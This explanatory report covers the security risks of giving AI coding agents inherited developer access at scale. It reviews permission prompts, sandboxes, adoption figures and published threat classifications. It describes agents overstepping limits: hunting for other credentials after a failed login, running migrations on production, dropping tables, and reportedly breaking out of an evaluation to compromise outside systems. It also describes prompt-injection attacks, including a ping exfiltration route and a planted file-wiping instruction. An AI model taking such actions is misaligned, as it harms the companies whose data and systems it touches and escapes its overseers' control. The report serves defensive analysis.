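# Security risks of deploying AI coding agents to large numbers of company developers

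## What coding agents are and how widely companies have deployed them

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write code, run commands, edit files and call other services. Two of the best known are Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in February 2025, and Codex, which OpenAI released two months later. Large companies now give these agents to their software developers, and a few have announced AI rollouts to tens or even hundreds of thousands of staff.

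An agent on a developer's computer normally has that developer's own access, so it can open, change or delete whatever the developer can. Passwords, customer records and running systems are at risk when a great many people work this way and often neither the agent nor a person questions a dangerous step before it happens.

### From code completion to agents

Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed code. The developer typed the start of a line, the tool suggested the rest, and the developer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. Suggested code didn't run until the developer ran it, so the developer had a chance to catch a bad suggestion first.

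An agent also runs commands. Suppose a developer at an online shop types "the checkout test fails, fix it". The agent first opens the test, then the code behind the checkout page, then perhaps a settings file. The language model only produces text, but some of that text has a fixed form that means "run this command". A surrounding program picks out the request, runs the command on the developer's machine and adds the output to what the model reads next. In this example, the model proposes running the test, and the program runs it and returns an error about a missing software library. The model then proposes downloading the library. The program downloads it and runs the test again, which now fails because the database lacks a column.

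At this point the agent could stop and report the problem, or write a change for a colleague to review. It could also connect to the database using the address and password from the settings file it read at the start, and add the column itself, even though the developer never mentioned a database. The loop continues, one command and one result at a time, until the model produces a final answer or the developer interrupts.

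Ghaffary reported in *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* (February 2026) that some users let Claude Code work for more than 45 minutes before stopping it, and that the average user spent 20 hours a week with it. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

### Permission prompts, sandboxes and credentials

At certain points in the loop, the agent must show a *permission prompt*, a message asking the developer to approve one action before it runs. An *allow rule* is a saved setting that lets a class of commands, such as those that start the project's tests, run without a prompt. In *bypass mode*, the agent runs everything without prompts. In OpenAI's Codex, the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, turns on this mode, and OpenAI recommends against using it.

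A *sandbox* limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply regardless of what the model does.

What a coding agent can do without approval depends on the product and its settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read files, edit them and run commands in the folder of a version-controlled project without asking. It must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. In the checkout example, the developer would see no prompt for the first test run but would see one for the library download. Connecting to a database on another machine would also need a prompt, but only while network access is off. A developer can turn on network access in the settings. The agent's commands can then reach any outside address unless the developer also turns on a separate filter, which is off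 by default. A developer who turns on network access to avoid approving downloads therefore also removes the prompt for database connections.

A *credential* is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Many security firms call it a secret. Developers' machines tend to hold many credentials, such as keys to cloud accounts, tokens for the service that stores the company's code, and database passwords in settings files like the one above. *Inherited access* is an agent's ability to use every permission and credential of the developer who runs it. This matters because a database receives the same user name whether the developer or the agent connects. When Codex tasks run on OpenAI's servers, however, OpenAI makes the configured credentials available during setup and removes them before the agent starts.

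Agents can also reach company systems without typing commands. The Model Context Protocol (*MCP*) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, including databases. Through an MCP connection, the agent calls a ready-made tool, such as one that runs a database query, and gets the result back. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled as destructive, but this rule relies on the tool's builder having labelled it correctly.

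*Prompt injection* is text planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. OpenAI warns of this risk with network access and web search. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages instead of the live web, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Even without an attacker, an agent may take an *overeager action*, a step to finish the task that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as adding the missing column.

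It would probably also count as *unreviewed database access*, reading or changing a company database without approval from a second person or a rule set up for that purpose. Companies can limit such actions with *managed settings*, agent settings that administrators fix for all developers.

### Where pushback can come from

*Pushback* here means that the agent or a person questions a risky action, refuses it or asks for confirmation before it is carried out. A colleague who reviews the finished code the next morning may catch a bad line, but it will be too late to stop the agent from deleting a table during testing.

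The model might output a warning that the column belongs to a shared database and request confirmation, or it might refuse. Nothing in the loop requires either response, because the surrounding program handles a command that would damage a database like any other command.

The developer can also read the proposed command at the permission prompt and refuse it. This fails if the developer doesn't read the command, or if allow rules or bypass mode have removed the prompt.

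Traditionally, a request for a new database column would have gone to a colleague, such as a database administrator, who might have asked what it was for. If the developer's credential allows the change, an agent that inherits the developer's access can make it without that conversation. A developer working by hand could also skip the conversation, but would know they were doing it.

Some products now offer an *automated permission check*, in which a second model decides, in place of the developer, whether an agent's action may run. In Codex, the check is optional. It looks for signs that the agent is sending data out, searching for credentials, weakening security settings or destroying something. It refuses actions it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has authorized them clearly enough. If the check malfunctions, the action does not run. The check only reviews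 actions that would have needed approval anyway. Actions allowed inside the sandbox run without this review, so an overly permissive sandbox weakens the check as well as other protections.

### How many developers use them

Whether "hundreds of thousands of developers" is a fair description depends on whether one counts across all companies or inside a single one.

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported on 2 June that Codex had more than 5 million weekly active users, about 20 percent of them "knowledge workers", meaning office staff who are not developers. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) adds that people using it for personal purposes made up a little over 5 percent. Subtracting both groups leaves somewhat under four million developers. This count comes from the company that sells Codex,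 and it includes freelancers and students, so it doesn't show how many of those developers work on a company's systems. Across all companies, the number is very likely at least several hundred thousand.

Later counts of Codex users are much larger but less informative, because since July OpenAI has tended to count Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work that month and merged the Codex app into its ChatGPT desktop app, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In August, the head of Codex said that Codex had passed 20 million weekly users, while internal OpenAI data obtained by the broadcaster CNBC gave about 20 million for the company's coding and work agents combined. Both numbers appear in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business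 site Huxiu, and they are probably the same count described in two ways. The earliest count below, for March, comes from Fortune (2026). The latest, which OpenAI gave at its developer conference, comes from 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), on the Chinese portal Sina.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | What OpenAI counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | over 1.6 million | Codex | Fortune |
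| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| Mid-July | over 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 董 |
| August | 20 million | Codex, or Codex and office agents | 虎嗅网 |
| 29 September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 新浪网 |

For a question about developers, the June figure is the more useful one, old as it is.

Anthropic has published no comparable number for Claude Code, and the figures that are available can't be converted into a number of developers. It disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) notes, but it didn't separate consumers from businesses or coders from other users. Its prospectus gives a better idea of how widely companies use its products. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than half of the Fortune 500 had each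 brought in at least $100,000 of revenue across all Anthropic products over the previous twelve months. Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to over $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网, and then growth slowed. TickerTrends, an outside tracker, put growth at 5.2 percent over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8 percent for Codex.

Counting people also understates how many agents are running. Help Net Security reported that by June, about half of Codex users had more than one task running at once at some point in a given day, up from under a third in mid-April. Engineering operations came up in 47 percent of weekly use, about as often as code implementation, at 46 percent.

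### Inside a single company

The largest announced rollout that includes a coding agent by name appears to be at Cognizant, an American IT services company that builds and runs software for other firms. In a press release of 4 November 2025, Cognizant (2025) promised to provide Claude to "up to 350,000 associates" in corporate functions, engineering and delivery teams. Anthropic gave the same number when describing the deal.

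Cognizant's figure of 350,000 is the maximum number of people who would get Claude, Anthropic's general AI model, not the number of developers with a coding agent. It includes people in corporate functions. The release lists Claude Code separately, as a tool for coding, testing, documentation and DevOps (the work of releasing and running software), and gives no number of users for it.

A year later the deployment was still under way. Business Standard reported that in November 2026 Cognizant formed a group of more than 25,000 people to deliver Claude to clients, and said it had trained or certified more than 44,000 staff on Claude. That is about an eighth of the ceiling, and a certificate does not show that its holder runs an agent every week. EconoTimes' *Cognizant Organizes OpenAI Delivery Group of More Than 25,000 Professionals* describes a similar group for OpenAI's products, announced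 on 30 October and starting with software engineering in Codex. A third group, for Google's Gemini, has more than 18,000 people. The same engineer could belong to more than one group, so the totals cannot simply be added. Cognizant had also said in April that it was building Codex into the daily work of its whole Software Engineering Group, but Express Computer's account does not give the number of engineers.

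Cognizant says that tens of thousands of its people work with products that include coding agents. Reaching hundreds of thousands of active coding-agent users is at most a plan. For security, the exact total matters less than whose systems are involved. Cognizant's engineers already use Codex on client projects, including the modernization of old systems, so the agents may have access to clients' code and data. Cognizant promises that engineers will review every consequential decision in its modernization projects, but how much protection this provides depends on which decisions the company treats as consequential.

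In 2026 Microsoft announced that the Indian IT companies Infosys, TCS and Wipro had each passed 100,000 seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, more than 300,000 in all. Many of the people at these firms are developers, but the product is an office assistant for reports, meetings and documents, separate from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's tool for programmers. The announcement still helps show how seats relate to use. People Matters' *Infosys, TCS and Wipro now have 300,000+ employees using Copilot* gives monthly active users as more than 91 percent at Infosys and more than 95 percent at Wipro, while TCS says that 86 percent of its licensed staff use AI in their daily work. The companies reported these figures themselves, and a single use in a month may be enough to count as active. Wipro's users averaged 23 AI-assisted actions a week, which is light use compared with Anthropic's figure of 20 hours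 a week for Claude Code.

OpenAI, which makes Codex, says that 98 percent of its employees use Codex agents, the highest adoption figure for a coding agent inside one company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every number in the underlying paper is OpenAI's own. The figure is weak evidence of how widely employees at a bank or a retailer would use the same tool.

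Some employers set targets for developers' use of AI. Amazon has reportedly set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Jacobs describes a company-wide push to increase use and scepticism among some of the engineers. The goal covers AI-assisted coding in general, so developers who only accept suggested lines would presumably count towards it. Jacobs does not say how many developers meet it.

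## Threat models of inherited access

When a coding agent runs a command on a developer's computer, the operating system checks whether the developer's account may run the command, but not whether the task requires it. The account has the same rights whether the developer has asked the agent to fix a typo or build a new payment page.

Security researchers often call inherited access *ambient authority*, because a program gets its permissions from the environment it runs in. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) attributes the risk to permissions beyond those the task needs. Goel, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the agent is "benign but fallible" and that all the software around it works as designed. Even under these assumptions, the excess permissions can lead to harm, because agents don't always use the least powerful tool that is sufficient. In Goel's small test,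 an agent used the command line in 4 of 10 runs of a task that needed only file tools.

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a privileged program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and can't keep the two apart. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies this to coding agents, whose two masters are the developer and whichever file, web page or tool description the agent read last. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) locates the weak point in the split between the model and the program around it. The program holds the user's privileges, but the model picks the names of the files and systems they are used on. If the model picks the wrong name, the program uses the user's full privileges on the wrong file or system.

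Limiting an agent to the permissions its task needs would reduce this risk, but those permissions are hard to determine. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its maker can list the permissions in advance. An agent's task arrives as a sentence and may change halfway through, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, so a person or a program would have to work out the right permissions from that sentence. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a further difficulty. An agent may keep a permission long after the step that needed it, such as network access that a developer turned on for a single download.

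An agent's access can extend beyond the developer's machine. Many companies have an automated pipeline that tests and releases code, and it often holds production credentials. Even a tightly sandboxed agent can use those credentials indirectly if it can start a job in the pipeline. Goel calls this privilege amplification.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the product's automated permission check, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

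The first threat model is overeager behavior, such as an agent using a credential it happened to find. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an authorization problem, separate from lack of skill. One test case asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of some production credentials. An agent that deletes that file along with the rubbish completes the task but destroys the credentials. Under the paper's definition, an action is overeager if the user didn't authorize it explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as the folder for login keys.

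An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far the effects of an action extend. For example, it may treat a shared database as a test copy or a colleague's code branch as its own. The third cause is prompt injection.

The fourth threat is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it didn't "currently see this in practice", though it evaluates every model for it. That statement is now old and predates July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about everyday coding work.

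The first two causes are hard to tell apart, even in Anthropic's own examples. Its internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches from a shared code store after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations (scripted changes to a database's tables) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, but the misread instruction looks at least as much like an honest mistake. A command log won't show which cause was responsible, because it records the commands that ran but not why the agent ran them.

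The cause of a harmful action may not matter much to a company deciding where to put a barrier. Anthropic's defense in all four cases is to block the action, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise calls for one boundary that holds against manipulation, model error and misaligned aims. The cause matters more when the defense is a written instruction. A note saying "this database is live" could prevent an honest mistake, but it is a poor defense against planted text that tells the agent to ignore such notes.

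### A failing test and a production password

The online shop from the previous section shows where each barrier is. Suppose a colleague changes the shop's *schema*, the layout of its database tables, so that every order has a column for delivery notes. The checkout test fails, and the developer types "the checkout test fails after the schema change, fix it".

The agent runs the test and gets an error about the missing column. It finds the colleague's migration and tries to run it on the test database. The login fails because the password has expired, but nobody has done anything wrong up to this point.

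The *agent's judgment* is the only barrier that matters at this point. The agent could stop and report the expired password. In a case from Anthropic's log, an agent responded to a failed login by searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. If the shop's agent does the same, it soon opens a settings file that contains the production password. The developer probably sees no *permission prompt*, since both Claude Code and Codex normally let an agent read project files without one. A *sandbox* could hide the file, but the file is in the project folder, which the agent has to read to do its job. The *database role*, the set of rights that a database attaches to a login, can't help yet because the agent hasn't contacted the production database. A *second reviewer* could only have helped weeks earlier, by objecting when someone saved the password in the file.

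Next, the model proposes running the migration with the production address and password. It could still recognize the risk at this step and stop. If the entry in the file is labeled "production", a cautious agent asks before running the migration, while an overeager one goes ahead. If the entry is labeled "main", an agent could honestly mistake the address for that of a test copy.

The permission prompt doesn't depend on the model getting this right, because the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, not the model, according to Anthropic's documentation. But if the migration is a Python script and the developer once allowed all Python commands to avoid interruptions, no prompt appears. Without that rule, the developer might see only a script name and a settings profile, and would have to recognize from those that the command alters live customer orders.

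The sandbox can stop the connection even if nobody is paying attention, as long as its network rules exclude the production database and the developer hasn't approved an exception. If the developer has turned on unfiltered network access, the connection goes through.

The database then checks the login's role. If the role were read-only, the database would reject any request to add a column, whoever sent it. Here, the password belongs to the login that the release system uses for schema changes, so the database adds the column.

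The shop also requires a second person to approve every schema change, but the release system enforces that rule, and the agent has bypassed that system. The review would have been a barrier only if the database accepted schema changes from the release system alone.

Finally, the agent points the test at the production database, where the column now exists. The test passes and leaves a few fake orders among the real ones. The agent accurately reports that the test passes.

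The full sequence is invented, but Anthropic's log records the search for other tokens and the attempted production migration as separate incidents. Each step, such as reading a settings file or running a migration, looks routine by itself. Goel treats this kind of chaining as a risk in its own right because a check that evaluates one action at a time may not flag any of them.

### Three published classifications

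Three papers from 2026 sort such failures into types, and each would describe the shop's problem differently.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) compares an agent's mandate with its effective authority. The mandate is what instructions, tickets and company policy support. Effective authority is what the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network reach, given the controls that hold. A flaw with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, usually has a patch, but a standing gap between mandate and authority has none, since every component may be working as documented. The paper names six recurring patterns of this gap, and two probably apply at the shop: "unmediated credential access", for the password in the file, and "collapsed environment boundaries", because routine development work could reach production.

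*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) focuses mainly on how agents log in to services and identifies four failure classes. "Ambient bearer secrets" are credentials that the agent can reach and that work for whoever holds them. "Over-broad scope" means that credentials permit more than the task requires or last longer than it needs. "In-agent controls" are safeguards that run inside the process they are supposed to restrain, so text that subverts the agent can also switch them off. "Missing attribution" means that a service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The shop also has this last problem, since its database log shows only the release system's login.

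*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) defines threats by the damage they do to an agent's "owner", meaning whoever deploys the agent, gives it access and answers for what it does. At the shop, that is the company, not the developer. An agent causes owner-harm if its actions leave the owner worse off. This definition could cover an ordinary bug, but the paper narrows it with eight categories. The migration would count as "unauthorized autonomy", a consequential step taken without the required confirmation. The fake orders would count as "asset destruction", which includes corrupted data.

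The three lists line up roughly as follows.

| Problem | Salomon and colleagues | Ganesan | Zhang and Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials within the agent's reach | Unmediated credential access | Ambient bearer secrets | Credential leak |
| More access than the task needs | Over-broad connector authority; collapsed environment boundaries | Over-broad scope | None |
| No reliable check before the action | Unsafe agency configuration | In-agent controls | Unauthorized autonomy |
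| No record of who or what acted | Unobserved execution reach | Missing attribution | None |
| Add-ons that nobody approved | Unreviewed installed capability | None | None |
| Type of damage | None | None | Infrastructure exposure; privacy exposure; inner circle leak (such as client lists); asset destruction; exfiltration via tools; hijacking |

All three lists include exposed credentials and missing or unreliable checks. The papers also agree that you can't tell whether an action is dangerous from the action alone. Zhang and Jiang state formally that the same action can harm one owner and not another, so a filter that checks only the action will miss some harm. For example, forwarding an email to an outside address is fine if the address belongs to the company's accountant.

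Salomon and colleagues report that three developers on one team had turned off per-command approvals for their coding agents, on machines that held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and everything in it, on production systems. The company lost nothing because both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, but nothing in the setup would have distinguished them from the customer list.

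The evidence for all three is thin. Salomon and colleagues describe only that case in detail, can't release the records, and work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They acknowledge that the case doesn't show how common the problem is. Ganesan draws on five public incidents, all attacks or demonstrations of attacks, each chosen to illustrate a different mechanism. These incidents can't show which failure class is most frequent, and none is a case of an agent simply being overeager. Ganesan also proposes a new login system for agents but hasn't fully built or tested it.

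*Owner-Harm* has the weakest connection to coding. Its documented cases include Slack's assistant, Microsoft's office assistant and an Air Canada chatbot that promised a refund the airline hadn't authorized. It describes coding agents deleting production folders as a pattern but cites no specific case. A single author labelled all 450 scenarios in the paper's test set, after tuning the safety system that the set was meant to test.

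Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and concluded that risk rises with the agent's authority to act. They also argue that most defenses rely on the model's own judgment, which was the first barrier to fail at the shop. Because their sources are mostly research papers, the review can't show how many companies keep a production password in a settings file.

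### What thousands of developers change

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent damages a production system once in every 100,000 tasks. The expected number of incidents per day is the number of developers, times the tasks each runs per day, times the chance of damage per task. If 50 developers each run ten tasks a day, there will be one incident every 200 working days on average, and their manager could reasonably believe that agents don't cause such damage. With 50,000 developers working at the same rate, there will be an average of five incidents a day.

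The company can no longer treat the event as a freak accident and needs people whose regular job includes cleaning up after it, even though no individual developer has become more dangerous.

Nobody has published a reliable figure to replace the invented one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the closest figures. It reports production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check. Both percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so the share among ordinary sessions is presumably far lower.

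Independent errors at least occur one at a time. In a *shared failure*, one faulty part that many developers use goes wrong for all of them at once, so an average of five errors a day could mean none for 199 days and a thousand on the 200th.

A single wrong setting can expose many developers at once. Claude Code used to ask before running many commands that could send data out, but it let `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could hide an instruction in a code file, have the agent read a secret key, and send the key out in the address that `ping` looked up. One wrong entry in the vendor's list of commands that needed no approval exposed every developer who relied on that list, however careful they were. A mistake in managed settings can also affect every developer who uses them, but an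 administrator can correct it for everyone at once.

Extensions are another shared component. In 2025 a hacker planted a prompt in the official extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling the agent to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud systems. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* that the tampered version passed Amazon's verification and stayed public for two days. Amazon said this version affected no customer resources. Connectors and shared document stores carry a similar risk inside a company. Jha and colleagues describe how anyone who can write to a company-wide search index can influence the answers agents give to other teams, who may never see the planted page.

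Independent and shared failures overlap. Thousands of agents running the same model will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, and agents running different models may make it too. When Qu and colleagues gave the same tidy-up request to four different agent products, three deleted the file containing the production credentials. Developers also make similar choices. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have saved an allow rule that permits almost any command. Although each developer made that choice separately, a single malicious package could exploit all of those rules.

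One error can also do wide damage if it hits a shared system, even when no shared part fails. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about two thousand *pods*, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. The automated check stopped it.

### The comparison with a human developer

A sceptic could reply that none of these risks is specific to agents. The developer at the shop could have opened the same file, copied the same password and run the same migration. On this view, the problem is the password in the file, which was there before anyone installed an agent. Amazon made a similar argument when it called one outage involving its AI tools "user error".

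The objection is right that the worst possible outcome depends on the account's rights, which are the same whether the developer or the agent uses it. Salomon and colleagues concede that they found only familiar root causes of risk, such as excessive permissions and misconfiguration. But the objection leaves out how likely the worst outcome is and whose instructions would lead to it.

Speed is the simplest difference, though perhaps not the strongest. Ganesan argues that borrowed credentials are riskier when an agent uses them, partly because the agent acts at machine speed and no person checks each step. A developer who has to look up a password, paste it and type a command has time to reconsider. A script is as fast as an agent, but somebody wrote it beforehand and could have read it through, whereas an agent makes up its commands as it goes. Jha and colleagues see an important change when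 people stop approving steps and review only the finished result, because a flaw can then reach shared systems before anyone looks.

Agents and developers differ more in how they handle outside text. Developers regularly read bug reports from strangers, but very few would follow an instruction in one to send their access keys to an address. People do fall for fraudulent emails, so the difference is one of degree. But a language model receives the developer's request and the stranger's bug report as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks one as an instruction and the other as information. An attacker who finds wording that works can also use it on every agent that reads the page. Ganesan adds that agents start other programs that the agents' own safeguards don't monitor. This seems less distinctive, because developers start such programs too.

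Some of the rules developers follow are unwritten. Someone who has worked at a company for three years knows that "main" is the live database and that only one colleague works on the orders table. An agent can follow such rules only if they appear in something it reads. In paired tests of Claude Code, Qu and colleagues found that overeager actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent of runs when they removed the statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Writing the rules down therefore appears to help a great deal, but the statement in the test set limits for one small task, and a company can't easily do that for everything its staff know. New employees don't know the unwritten rules either, which is a reason not to give them access to the orders table in their first week.

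These differences matter because companies set developers' permissions with people in mind. Leaving a developer with access to forty systems is fairly safe if she uses only three and would have to go looking for the rest. An agent may start looking for those other systems within seconds of a failed login.

Developers aren't always safer than agents. They get tired and approve things without reading them, and a few are dishonest. In Anthropic's own tests, its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, although Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production. The objection depends on how often developers damage production systems with an agent compared to without one, but neither Anthropic's tests nor any of the three classifications measures this.

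## Usage data, surveys and field studies of how much developers check

Developers approve almost every permission prompt they see. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code's permission settings, as part of its case for replacing most prompts with an automated check. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
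|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had created an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

A high approval rate is consistent with careful checking, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9 percent of them, almost the same as someone who clicks "yes" every time without looking. The actual rate is lower than 99.9 percent, presumably because people also refuse commands that are merely wrong or unnecessary. To tell careful users from careless ones, you need to know how many dangerous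 prompts they approve, which Anthropic tried to measure in a separate test with 1,053 paid testers.

The 97 percent figure also covers only the prompts that still appear. When a developer saves a rule that automatically allows test runs, for example, those runs drop out of the count. The remaining prompts should be less routine on average, which makes the figure look somewhat worse.

Claude Code can show a written plan of what it will do before it starts. Users reject plans 13 times as often as they refuse single actions, which shows that they do disagree with the agent, at least when they have something readable to judge. But many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since developers also reject plans to ask for a different design. Developers who use plans may also already be more careful than others.

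Part of the difference probably comes from what each message contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs of several agents and finds that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Users see more when they approve file edits, which come with previews, or whole plans, but not when they approve individual commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

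The same paper examined 290 reports of file damage involving agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information about the command's effect; some reports involved both. Because the sample includes only reports of damage, it can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

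### Allow rules and bypass mode

Many users have removed the prompts that would matter most. Anthropic reports that 5 percent have a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43 percent have a rule allowing an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs any script it is given. A rule like that could have let the online shop's migration run without a prompt. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with an allow rule has one that permits almost any action. In June the share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

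The 62 percent figure is harder to interpret because it counts people who once clicked "don't ask again" together with people who always work in bypass mode. Clicking "don't ask again" may also save a credential in the resulting rule if the approved command contained one.

A more useful figure is that a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode. The danger depends on where the agent runs. Bypass mode can be sensible in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials, but on a laptop that holds production passwords it removes one of the few remaining barriers. Anthropic's figures combine the two cases.

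OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, appear to have published no comparable rates. Their products offer similar ways to skip prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Copilot's command-line tool has a "YOLO mode" and Cursor has "Auto-Run", while Codex and Copilot can approve actions automatically inside a sandbox. Anthropic says sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. Approval rates from different products would be hard to compare even if every company published them, because prompts that appear only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox cover a different, and probably riskier, set of actions.

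### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated check in real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

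The unrequested production-level harm mentioned earlier means an action of severity 7 or higher. It occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent with the automated check. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These shares are weak evidence about ordinary sessions, and the two groups may not be comparable. The automated check lets the agent work longer without interruption, and a longer session is more likely to be flagged for something harmless. Flagging more harmless sessions would lower the percentage without preventing any damage.

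Another problem is that anyone using the check in May or June had chosen it, or had an administrator who did, because it didn't become the default on any plan until August. Those users may have been more cautious or had safer work to do. Assigning the mode at random would have prevented this.

The sessions came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Companies that forbid this are missing from the comparison, and those with sensitive production data seem especially likely to forbid it. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded or how often a person agreed with the model's grades.

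"Manual approval" also doesn't mean that somebody approved every action. With so many broad allow rules in place, some of the harmful commands may have run without a prompt. The automated check suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that those rules would have let through, and not from judging commands better than people do. A company choosing between the two settings would still benefit, but the advantage is weaker evidence of how well developers judge the prompts they read.

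### Approval and interruption with experience

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The data covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the post appeared in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

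Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That seems plausible for ordinary coding, where a developer can discard a bad edit, but it is less reassuring for credentials and databases. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but deleting a table can take less than a second, so the developer may interrupt after the table is gone. Developers also mostly seem to interrupt for other reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action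 isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although the list is incomplete.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 11 percent of all its stops were to get approval before acting, and 12 percent were to request missing credentials or access. The agent at the online shop should have requested a new password when the test database rejected its expired one. But the 12 percent figure counts only the times an agent stopped, so it can't show how often one looked for another password instead.

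Anthropic also studied human involvement outside Claude Code, in a sample of nearly one million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About half of these actions were software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the actions in the sample, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because the classifying model sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved. The rate was 87 percent on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and some of those may have been tests.

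### What developers say about their own checking

Usage data shows what people clicked, but not whether they read the request first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

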